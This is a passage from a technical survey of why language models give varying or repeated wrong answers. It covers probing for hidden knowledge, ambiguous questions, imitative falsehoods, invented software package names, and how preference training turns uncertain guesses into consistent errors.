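Orgad and colleagues report gains of 30 to 40 percentage points on some of the patterns where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The comparison with a random sample is the most useful here, because each of those rows includes only questions that the model answered correctly at least once. The probe beat a random sample by 33 to 38 points in the middle three rows, so the activations contained information about the right answer that the sampled answers didn't show.

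Across all questions the gain was much smaller. The probe did 4 points better than taking the most common answer, partly because it can't choose a right answer that the model never produced. On trivia, in the models without post-training, the probe did no better than the most common answer. It scored 62% against 65% for Mistral, and both methods scored 68% for Llama. The singleton theorem applies to models without post-training, and for them the experiment gives little evidence of extra knowledge behind varying answers.

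### Right answers that sampling never finds

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that doesn't appear even in a very large number of samples. They asked three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, book authors, product makers and musicians' record labels. These questions have a single right answer that is hard to guess. For each question they drew 1,000 samples, and they added the right answer to the sampled answers if none contained its standard wording.

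Their definition of knowledge depends on how well a model ranks these candidates. Pair every right answer with every wrong one, and let $S$ be a score computed from the model. The model's knowledge of the fact is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which } S(\text{right}) > S(\text{wrong})}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

They say that a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any score based on its token probabilities.

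For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability of generating them placed the right answer above the wrong one in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and a probe did so in all eight.

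Averaged over the three models, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best score based on token probabilities. For example, if that score ranked half of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, where asking the model about each answer worked nearly as well as the probe.

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. Gekhman and colleagues found that on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. Some of these successes could be luck, since randomly ranking one right and 20 wrong answers puts the right one first about 5% of the time. But the probe ranked the right answer first on roughly one in six of the questions where sampling had failed, so luck is unlikely to explain all of these successes unless the lists of wrong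 answers were very short.

The same experiment also suggests that the knowledge was often missing. When the right answer was always on the list, the probe chose it on only 32% of questions. On the other 68%, the model may have had no useful information, or may have had information that a simple probe couldn't read.

Both studies used small models. Calderon and colleagues tested larger ones and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in their benchmark, and that many errors came from failures to recall them. The models had the most trouble with rarely mentioned facts and with questions that reversed the direction in which a fact is usually stated. Reasoning before answering helped them recall some of the facts they had missed. The benchmark's questions draw on Wikipedia, which these models have almost certainly seen. Recall failure can't explain errors about facts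 a model never saw, such as a stranger's birthday.

### What a probe may be reading

A sceptic can reply that these probes measure something other than knowledge, such as likelihood. If right answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones, a probe could succeed by detecting how probable each answer was.

Likelihood can't explain the most striking results. In the second row of Orgad and colleagues' table, one wrong answer was more common than the right one, so a probe that followed likelihood would usually have chosen wrongly. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also ranked first some answers that the model had failed to produce in 1,000 attempts. If anything, its training favored likely answers, because the right examples were greedy answers and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable answers more common.

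A probe might also detect only general uncertainty, which could indicate that an answer was likely to be wrong without giving any information about the right one. Orgad and colleagues could predict from the activations for one greedy answer whether resampling would give more than ten different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse at predicting whether one wrong answer would dominate (0.59 to 0.67). Gekhman and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing answers to the same question, since general uncertainty about the question would affect all the candidates.

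The probes' failure to transfer between tasks is harder to dismiss. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scored above chance, but they rarely beat a simple score based on the logits of the answer's tokens. The exceptions were mainly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The probes therefore don't seem to detect a general marker of truth. A probe trained on thousands of trivia questions could have partly learned what sort of answer such questions usually have.

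Gekhman and colleagues' comparison raises a similar concern. Their probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four kinds of fact, while the scores based on token probabilities had no training, so some of the gap may come from what the probe learned about the task. They also tested only three such scores, and a better one might close part of the gap.

Even so, the evidence is strong enough to conclude that a model sometimes has information about the right answer when its answers vary or are wrong. How often this happens is much less certain. The Volvo example also shows that a model can have hidden knowledge when its answers are fairly consistent, because that model would have said "BMW" about three times in four.

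### Questions with more than one right answer

Some answers vary because the question has more than one correct answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical questions. A well-informed model should always name insulin as the hormone that someone with type 1 diabetes lacks, because no other answer is correct. But it may name different drugs for type 2 diabetes, since doctors may prescribe metformin, a sulfonylurea or another drug.

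Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the model's own limitations epistemic. Tomov and colleagues separate them with a standard identity. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of answers and $p$ is the model's, then

$$-\sum_a p^*(a)\ln p(a) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p).$$

The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the entropy of the true distribution of answers. The second, the epistemic part, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If a question has one right answer, the first term is zero and the second becomes $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$.

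One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, which consists of heat, fuel and oxygen. They counted how often each component appeared with the subject in a body of text, and used the resulting shares of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 as the true distribution. A model that matched these shares exactly would have a semantic entropy of about 1.1 nats. That is close to the 1.28 nats for the four conflicting dates in the bridge example, even though every answer here is correct.

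No score calculated from the model's answers alone can solve this problem. Suppose a model names three drugs equally often. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if all three are equally good answers, but $\ln 3$, or 1.10, if only one is right. The model's answers have the same distribution in both cases, which differ only in how many right answers the question has.

Tomov and colleagues tested existing uncertainty measures on two sets of such questions and found that the measures' performance fell to nearly random. However, their standard is unusual. They count a model that always answers "heat" as uncertain because it never mentions fuel or oxygen, even though its answer is always right. The result therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy fails to detect false answers to these questions.

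Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested error detection more directly. Their test included ambiguous questions, such as "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Valid answers are 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. When it also used an estimate of the question's ambiguity, the predicted chance fell to about zero.

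They measured how much a detector helps when a system rejects its most suspect answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3 14B, semantic entropy scored 0.42 on AmbigQA, a dataset with many ambiguous questions, and 0.64 on TriviaQA. Adding the estimate of ambiguity raised the scores to 0.51 and 0.76. They report that even in TriviaQA, about 16% of the questions are ambiguous.

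Ambiguity doesn't seem to cause much of the variation in practice, though. In Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on TriviaQA. So the model's answers varied only slightly more on ambiguous questions, perhaps because it usually settled on one reading. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that entropy and agreement between samples remained robust measures on questions with several answers. Answers can therefore vary because a question is ambiguous rather than because the model lacks knowledge, but researchers disagree about how often this happens.

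Semantic entropy can also rise when answers differ only in detail, as with the BSkyB dates. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century".

Clarifying a question can show whether it was ambiguous. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns medical questions, describes methods that generate several clarified versions of a question and compare the answers. If someone asks separately for the total number of levels in Pac-Man and the answers stop varying, the original wording caused the variation. Clarification helps less with a question about drugs for type 2 diabetes, because several may remain reasonable choices.

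### Half-learned facts and slips in reasoning

Knowledge can also be partial. When Orgad and colleagues asked the post-trained Mistral model which letter appears in none of the names of the US states, it answered Q, which is correct, 15 times and X, which appears in Texas and New Mexico, 15 times. A model with no information would be unlikely to narrow the alphabet down to two letters.

A model can know something about a fact and still give varying answers, which is clearer when there are many possible answers. Suppose a model gives someone's true birthday a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest over other dates. Its answers vary a lot, and most are wrong. But 0.3 is about 110 times the probability of picking the right date at random, so the model has learned something about this birthday, though too little to be reliable.

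A model's answers to a long calculation can vary even when it has all the knowledge it needs. If a solution takes 20 steps and each has a 2% chance of a slip, about a third of the attempts will contain at least one. Different slips usually lead to different wrong answers. In one of Orgad and colleagues' problems, a skyscraper is now 100 years old, and the task is to work out how long it will be until five years before its 200th anniversary. The post-trained Mistral model correctly answered 95 in 14 of the 30 samples, and its other answers included 87, 91, 96 and 202.

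Choosing the most common answer among several samples should help when a model's errors are slips scattered across different wrong answers. On Orgad and colleagues' mathematics problems, this kind of voting roughly doubled the accuracy of the models without post-training compared with their greedy answers, from 25% to 49% for Mistral and from 30% to 62% for Llama. Voting accounts for only part of these gains, because a single random sample was already more accurate than the greedy answer in both models. For the post-trained Mistral model, voting raised accuracy only from 55% to 57%.

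Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a similar case. DeepSeek-V3 gave varying wrong answers, but DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the original errors to the model being bad at this task, partly because it receives the word as tokens instead of letters. The training data was not missing a fact about the word, as it might be missing a private birthday.

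### Which versions of the argument hold

Varying answers don't prove that a fact is absent from the model. But if a question has one right answer and the model's answers vary widely, the model can't be giving the right one a high probability. Tomov and colleagues prove this in general. With ten possible answers and an entropy of 2 nats, for example, no answer can have a probability above about 0.4. That is enough reason for a user to distrust a single sample, whether the model never learned the fact or failed to recall it.

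Ma and colleagues argue that semantic entropy doesn't capture missing knowledge at all, because a model can repeat one wrong answer. Their objection doesn't affect the narrower claim, which is only about answers that vary.

Variation can also be evidence that a model lacks a fact. This evidence is strongest when the fact is obscure and arbitrary, such as a private person's birthday, and the one right answer never appears among many samples. It is much weaker if the question is ambiguous, the answer takes many steps, or the fact appears often in public text. In those cases, clarifying the question or letting the model reason at more length may make its answers consistent without supplying new facts.

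## Whether a repeated error shows a learned misconception

A wrong answer that never varies may be a falsehood the model learned, but the repetition alone doesn't prove it. A model that learned a myth in training gives the myth nearly all the probability, so it repeats the myth in every sample. Tan and colleagues list common misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes of consistent errors, but they leave the question open.

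Inferring a learned misconception from a repeated error has the same weakness as inferring missing knowledge from varying answers. Repetition shows that one wrong answer has most of the probability in a particular context, but a learned falsehood is only one possible cause. The model may instead represent the task badly, be swayed from its usual answer by something in the conversation, or be continuing from a guess it made a few sentences earlier. The cause matters in practice because removing myths from the training data won't correct errors that occur because the model can't see the letters in a word.

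### Falsehoods in the training text

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to draw out falsehoods that models have learned, rather than errors caused by a failure to learn. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned to multiply reliably. Other false answers are common in the training text, so a model that predicts the text well will produce them. Lin and colleagues call these imitative falsehoods. They expected larger models to make fewer multiplication mistakes but repeat more myths, because larger models predict text better.

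The results fitted this prediction. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family of open models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best result was 58% truthful answers, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A person who could use the internet answered 94% of the questions truthfully.

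Two features of the test could have produced this trend without any imitation. The scoring treats "No comment" as truthful, which favours small models that give empty answers. Lin and colleagues had also tested their first batch of questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, so the 437 that remained were biased against that model.

Lin and colleagues responded to both concerns. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't score by being vague, although no model did significantly better than guessing. The GPT-Neo/J models, which nobody had used to select questions, showed the same trend. They also changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia questions of the same form. Larger models did better on these control questions, so the form of the questions wasn't the problem. Paraphrasing the original questions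 barely changed the scores.

These checks make imitation the most likely explanation for many of the errors, but none of them involved searching the training text for the falsehoods. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not rule out weaknesses related to the questions' meaning.

The scaling trend is now mostly of historical interest. It came from models that, with one exception, had only been pretrained, and Lin and colleagues already expected fine-tuning to help more than increasing model size. Kalai and colleagues say that post-training has since reduced common misconceptions. Small models, at least, still have some. Qwen2 7B got 56% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong in the steering experiment in *The Confidence Manifold*.

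### A nonsense phrase with a history

Researchers can sometimes trace a repeated error to its source. For example, "vegetative electron microscopy" names a technique that doesn't exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase to two papers from the 1950s. When the papers were later digitized, the process joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next. The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

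By April 2025, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was in 22 papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the publisher Elsevier at first defended it as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations were all forms of the phrase. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The researchers compared what is public about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of scraped web pages, as the most likely source.

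A made-up technique is a useful marker because a model is unlikely to arrive at this particular phrase by reasoning. If several models produce it, they almost certainly learned it from text. It is less certain that the text came from Common Crawl, because GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 in size as well as in training data, and a larger model may memorize a rare phrase that a smaller one does not.

The test also doesn't show that the models treat the technique as real, because a model that continues a garbled scan with the garbled words has predicted the document correctly. For the error to count as a learned misconception in the full sense, a model would also have to produce the phrase when answering an ordinary question about microscopes.

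### A falsehood that may not come from any text

Errors about the seahorse emoji are harder to explain. The emoji has never existed, but heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 struggling to find it and reports that Claude does little better. Many people on social media are sure they remember it.

duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations from Theia Vogel, who studied the error. Models may have learned the falsehood from all the people who believe it. Or they may have generalised from true facts, since Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, includes many other sea animals. In fact, someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

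If the second explanation is right, the model would make the same error even if nobody had ever written that the emoji exists. The guess is sensible and stable but happens to be wrong, as with the Icelandic singer's birthplace. Deleting false statements from the training data would not correct the error, though adding a clear statement that there is no seahorse emoji might.

### When the model represents the task badly

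A model can also repeat an error when everything in its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, a simple kind of language model from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from only the two words before it. Consider two sentences to complete:

- She lost it and was completely out of…
- He lost it and was completely out of…

The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. These are "out of" in both sentences, so the model must assign the same probabilities in both. If it gives "her" probability $p$ and "his" probability $1-p$, it is wrong with probability $1-p$ on the first sentence and $p$ on the second, which averages to one half for any $p$.

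This follows from a more general result about questions with one right answer among $C$ choices. If $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error rate that any model of a given type could achieve at classifying answers as right or wrong, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}.$$

For the trigram model, $C$ is 2 and $\text{opt}$ is 1/2, so the error rate is at least 1/2.

Whether such an error repeats depends on the training text. Suppose "out of his mind" is 19 times as common as "out of her mind". The trigram model then completes the sentence about the woman with "his" in 95% of samples. This is close to a consistent error, even though the training text contains no false or ungrammatical sentences.

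Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" causes a similar problem for modern models, which receive the word as tokens. DeepSeek-V3 kept answering 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed, with answers as high as 6 and 7. These errors are less consistent than a repeated myth, since the answers varied within a small range, but it is implausible that the models learned them from claims on the web about how many Ds the word contains.

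The success of DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before counting, is better evidence. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, that data is unlikely to have caused V3's error. They mention unfamiliar questions as another possible factor, but think it less important because R1 answered the same question correctly.

An error that disappears when the model can reason is unlikely to be a firmly learned falsehood. If the error persists, it may still come from faulty reasoning rather than a learned falsehood. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3, the wrong answers that remained with reasoning on were more alike than those given with it off.

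### When context overrides knowledge

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model can demonstrably answer. They tested seven Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, which is drawn from real Google searches. Their procedure has three steps.

The researchers first asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They kept a question only if all six answers exactly matched the correct one. They then put the remaining questions in two new settings. One was a message in a childlike tone about a big school project. In the other, a student called Bob answers questions on a hard test that he only needs to pass. Both included a worked example to guide the model to the right answer. Finally, they took the greedy answers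 that had become wrong and measured how certain the model was of them.

They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones, using equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. In the post-trained Mistral model with the childlike setting, about 20% of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.9. In the version without post-training, about 20% had a first-token probability of at least 0.5.

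The model gave the right answer six times out of six under a plainer prompt, so these errors can't come from a falsehood that it treats as the answer in every context. But someone who resampled the question inside the school-project conversation could get the same wrong answer nearly every time.

Simhi and colleagues then asked whether the confident errors were just noise. They compared the sets of questions that produced them in the two settings, using the Jaccard similarity. For two sets $A$ and $B$, this is the number of items in both divided by the number in either:

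$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the similarity was 27%. Random selections of the same size from the model's wrong answers had a similarity of just under 4%. If each setting had produced 100 confident errors, about 43 questions would have been on both lists, compared with about 7 by chance. The similarity was above chance in every combination of model, dataset and measure, but sometimes only slightly. For the same model on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, it was 7%, compared with 3% by chance.

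This shows that some questions are prone to confident errors in both settings, but not that the model gives the same wrong answer in both, since the comparison only counts questions. The chance baseline is also easy to exceed. Certainty probably depends partly on the question, for instance on how many plausible first words an answer could have, so the same questions would tend to score high in any setting.

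The settings also complicate the result. According to the test scenario, most students get at most three out of four questions right, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. A model that gives Bob a wrong answer may therefore be portraying a believable student. Confident errors also appeared in the childlike setting, which has no such hint, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### When a model builds on its own guess

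In a long answer, an error can begin as a random draw and then become stable, because each token a model writes becomes part of the text it continues. Suppose a model invents a biography and samples Lyon as the birthplace, though it could as easily have sampled Lille. The later sentences about school and a first job will tend to fit Lyon. Anyone who resamples only those later sentences will see a consistent story.

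In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied long factual answers from Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. A version of Claude with web search checked every claim. Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of the first claim in a run of consecutive unsupported claims with that of the later claims in the run.

| Model | First unsupported claim (nats) | Following unsupported claims (nats) | Fall |
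|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% |

There were also nearly four times as many following claims (10,900 compared with 2,858), so most of the fabrications occurred where semantic entropy was a weaker warning sign.

Chakrabarti says semantic entropy goes "blind" on these claims, which is too strong for a fall of about a third. The comparison also covers only unsupported claims. True claims may also vary less later in an answer, because there is more text to constrain them. If so, part of the fall would have nothing to do with fabrication.

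One unsupported claim made another more likely. In the 8B model, about 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of those that followed an unsupported claim, a rate 1.71 times as high. For the 0.6B model, the rates were about 74% and 80%. Difficult topics could explain some of this, because a model that knows little about a subject will make several errors in a row without one causing the next. Chakrabarti therefore looked separately at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained.

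Chakrabarti's explanation of why a model's own uncertainty misses these errors relies on a comparison with a stronger model. If $p_M(x)$ is the model's probability for a possible next token $x$ and $p_O(x)$ is the stronger model's, their disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x).$$

Averaging over tokens drawn from $p_M$, the mean square of the disagreement splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

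Chakrabarti calls the variance of $\delta$ "risk". Suppose the first model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If the stronger model does the same, the risk is zero. If the stronger model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the values of $\delta$ are −0.59 and 1.61, and the risk is about 1.2. The first model's probabilities are the same in both cases, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart. After a fabrication, entropy fell by half within one token, while risk took three to five tokens to halve.

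To test whether risk causes later errors, Chakrabarti adjusted the model's probabilities as it wrote, at points where it diverged sharply from the stronger model. The adjustment reduced the variance of $\delta$ but kept its mean fixed. It cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. It prevented 21% to 60% of second fabrications when applied only between one fabrication and the next claim.

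This supports the idea that later errors depend on what happens after the first one. But the adjustment uses the stronger model's scores for every candidate token, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge, even with the mean held fixed.

The title's claim that reliability gets worse with size also needs qualification. On one set of prompts, Qwen3 32B deteriorated faster than the 0.6B model over the course of an answer but was far more accurate throughout. Its error rate rose by 153%, from about 11% to roughly 28%, while the smaller model's rose by 14%, from 63% to about 72%.

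### Telling the causes apart

Resampling alone can't separate these causes, but other tests can, at least partly. The table shows what to expect from each cause, including sensible guesses from a pattern, of which the seahorse emoji may be an example.

| Cause of the repeated error | Is the falsehood in the training text? | What usually changes the answer | Would other models share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
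| Learned falsehood | Yes | Little, short of more training or outside information | Yes, if they learned from the same text |
| Sensible guess from a pattern | Not necessarily | Information about the exception | Yes, if they learned the same pattern |
| Badly represented task | Not necessarily | Room to reason step by step | Yes, if they process text in a similar way |
| Context that overrides knowledge | Not necessarily | Removing the context | Perhaps, in the same context |
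| Building on an early guess | Not necessarily | Asking about the claim in a new conversation | Rarely, if the first guess was random |

The most direct test for a learned falsehood is to search for it in the training text, but developers seldom publish everything a model learned from. Finding the falsehood there also doesn't prove that it caused the error, because a collection of web pages large enough to train a model contains a false answer to almost any popular question, along with the true one. Knowing how often each appears would help. A better test would be to train two similar models, one with the false statements and one without them, and compare their answers. Tan and colleagues recommend this sort of controlled experiment.

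An easier test is to reword the question or ask it in a new conversation. If a model repeats an error in one conversation but answers correctly in a new one, the context or an earlier guess probably caused it. If the error persists, it is more likely that the model learned a falsehood, but also more likely that it is guessing from a pattern or represents the task poorly. For example, a model may miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" however the question is worded, because it still receives the word as tokens.

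Comparing models helps identify errors that begin at random. Two models are unlikely to produce the same obscure false detail by chance. If both produce the same one, they probably share a source, a pattern or a way of processing text, though the comparison doesn't show which.

### How often models share errors

Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. That share would probably be higher if most repeated errors were popular myths that any model learns from the web.

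The figure understates how much the models have in common, though. An error counts as shared only if both models give it in all 15 samples, and even an error with a probability of 0.9 per sample usually fails that test. Llama is also five times as large as the other model and answers more of the questions correctly, so an error that only the smaller model makes could still have come from a myth in both models' training text.

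Using a different measure, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more agreement. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On a set of questions with three wrong options each, random choices among those options would match a third of the time, and real models matched substantially more often. Two related Llama models matched 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one builds on the other. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size, and between more accurate models.

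The two results don't conflict, because their denominators differ. Suppose one model makes 100 errors. A second model gets 16 of those questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer on 10 of them. The second model repeats 10% of the first model's errors, but the two models agree on 63% of the questions that both get wrong.

The multiple-choice format also makes agreement between models more likely, as it does between samples. A baseline of one third assumes that the three wrong options are equally attractive. If one is more plausible than the others, models can agree above that baseline without having learned any falsehood.

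When nearly every model gives the same "wrong" answer, that is a good reason to check the answer key before looking for a misconception, because the answer may be correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 failed on 160 of them. If the models chose randomly among nine wrong options, the most popular one would attract about 23% of them. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong option. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were exceptional, and most of the test's official answers are correct.

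### Invented software packages

Software package names are a hard case because different kinds of evidence conflict. Programmers install packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can register an invented name and publish malware under it.

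Many invented package names come back when someone repeats the prompt. IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports an experiment by Joe Spracklen and colleagues, who reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, ten times each. The models repeated 43% of the invented packages in all ten runs. A name with a probability of 0.9 would appear in ten independent runs only 35% of the time, so the models must have given some of these names an even higher probability.

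When one model repeated an invented name, other models didn't necessarily produce it too. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that Spracklen's team found that 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. This suggests most of the names weren't common falsehoods on the web. But this count weights a name that appeared once the same as one that appeared hundreds of times.

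This weighting makes a large difference in Churilov's results. In April 2026, he collected nearly 200,000 answers to coding prompts from two Claude models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In November, he checked the package names against the live registries and found 2,282 distinct invented names. Of these, 104 (under 5%) came from all five models, but they accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or about 42%.

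The Jaccard similarity between two models' invented names ranged from 0.17 to 0.34. The highest was between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the lowest, at 0.18. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the opposite, that models from the same developer agreed more, but a single pair is weak evidence against it.

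*WildCode Revisited* (2025) came to a different conclusion about newer models. In code from five of them, 47 of the 403 Python modules were invented, and the paper attributed these to one-off mistakes rather than to models inventing the same name. But its sample was much smaller than Churilov's. Only about one in twenty of Churilov's invented names was common to all five models, so a small sample could easily miss most of the shared ones.

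Churilov proposes two explanations for the shared names. The first is shared training text. A Python package can have one name for installing it and another for using it in code, as when programmers install PyYAML but write "import yaml". Tutorials that use an informal name could teach several models to install a package under a name that doesn't exist. The second is that models extend a naming convention too far. Parts of the Ember web framework have names such as "@ember/service" that look like the names of separate packages, but these parts come only with the main package.

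About half of the 104 shared names differ by a single character from the name of a real package. These could be garbled versions of real names, which would be another explanation that involves no false statement in the training text. But the two registries contain roughly five million names, so some of these near matches must be coincidences.

Faulty marking was a problem here too. An earlier version of Churilov's list included 26 names that the models had used correctly in import statements, which is why the models agreed on them.

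Churilov can't tell shared training text from shared conventions, and none of the developers of these models publishes its full training data. Researchers could take a model whose training data is public, such as Ai2's OLMo, collect the names it invents repeatedly, and search that data for them. If a name appears in old tutorials as something to install, the model probably learned a falsehood. If it appears nowhere, the model most likely combined the names of real packages, and the error can be just as consistent.

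## How training after pretraining affects which errors repeat

Post-training can make an error repeat without teaching the model any new falsehood. After pretraining, a model may spread probability over several answers to a question. Later training may then move nearly all of that probability onto one answer, and if that answer is wrong, the model will repeat the error nearly every time it is resampled.

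### How a varied guess becomes a fixed one

Much of post-training relies on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to score answers in a way that predicts their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

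Both methods hold the model close to its starting point, and a number $\beta$ sets how tightly. If an answer $a$ has probability $p_0(a)$ before training and reward $r(a)$, the ideal result of training is

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}.$$

A small $\beta$ turns minor differences in reward into large differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.4 multiplies an answer's odds by $e^4$, or about 55.

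Take the earlier example of the bridge, and suppose that it really opened in 1908. The people comparing answers don't know the date, but they slightly prefer the answers that give 1912, perhaps because those happen to read better. If that preference is worth 0.4 in reward, training has this effect:

| Opening year | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.40 | 0.973 |
| 1921 | 0.30 | 0.013 |
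| 1908 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.009 |
| 1931 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 1.28 nats | 0.15 nats |
| **Chance that ten samples all agree** | 0.01% | 76% |

The model has no more information about the bridge than before, but resampling no longer reveals that it is guessing. Training doesn't always have this effect. If all four years had earned the same reward, the formula would have left their probabilities unchanged, and if the reviewers had looked up the date, training would have made the model consistently answer 1908.

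Fine-tuning on example answers can also make a model's answers less varied. The model learns to imitate the examples, so if they come from a few sources that answer in similar ways, its answers become similar too.

### Fewer distinct answers on TruthfulQA

Liu found that 40% of TruthfulQA questions produced a single group of answers across ten samples from a post-trained Qwen3 14B. To see how much of this came from post-training, Liu tested the model on 200 of the questions before and after post-training. The share with a single group rose from 1.0% to 28.5%, and the average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6.

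The figure of 9.3 probably overstates how many different answers the pretrained model gave. Liu grouped answers by overlapping text, which separates answers that differ only in wording, and a model without post-training often strays from the question.

Liu also tried token entropy on the questions with a single group, where semantic entropy does no better than chance. Token entropy measures how unsure the model is about each next token, averaged over the greedy answer. It scored 0.603, meaning it would be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one in about 60% of comparisons. Even this weak result is uncertain, because a small Llama model marked the answers and its marks agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time. On a sample of 200 questions, adding token entropy to answer length also did not detectably improve the prediction of errors.

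Liu's explanation is that preference training suppresses differences between answers much more than uncertainty about individual tokens. The evidence comes from Zephyr 7B, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training. Its token entropy fell from 1.175 to 0.776 nats over post-training, which leaves 66%. But its semantic entropy fell only from 2.17 to 1.90 nats, which leaves 87%, so in this model the token-level signal shrank more. (Ten samples can't score above 2.30 nats, which may hide some of the loss in semantic entropy.)

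The rate of single-group questions varies greatly between models.

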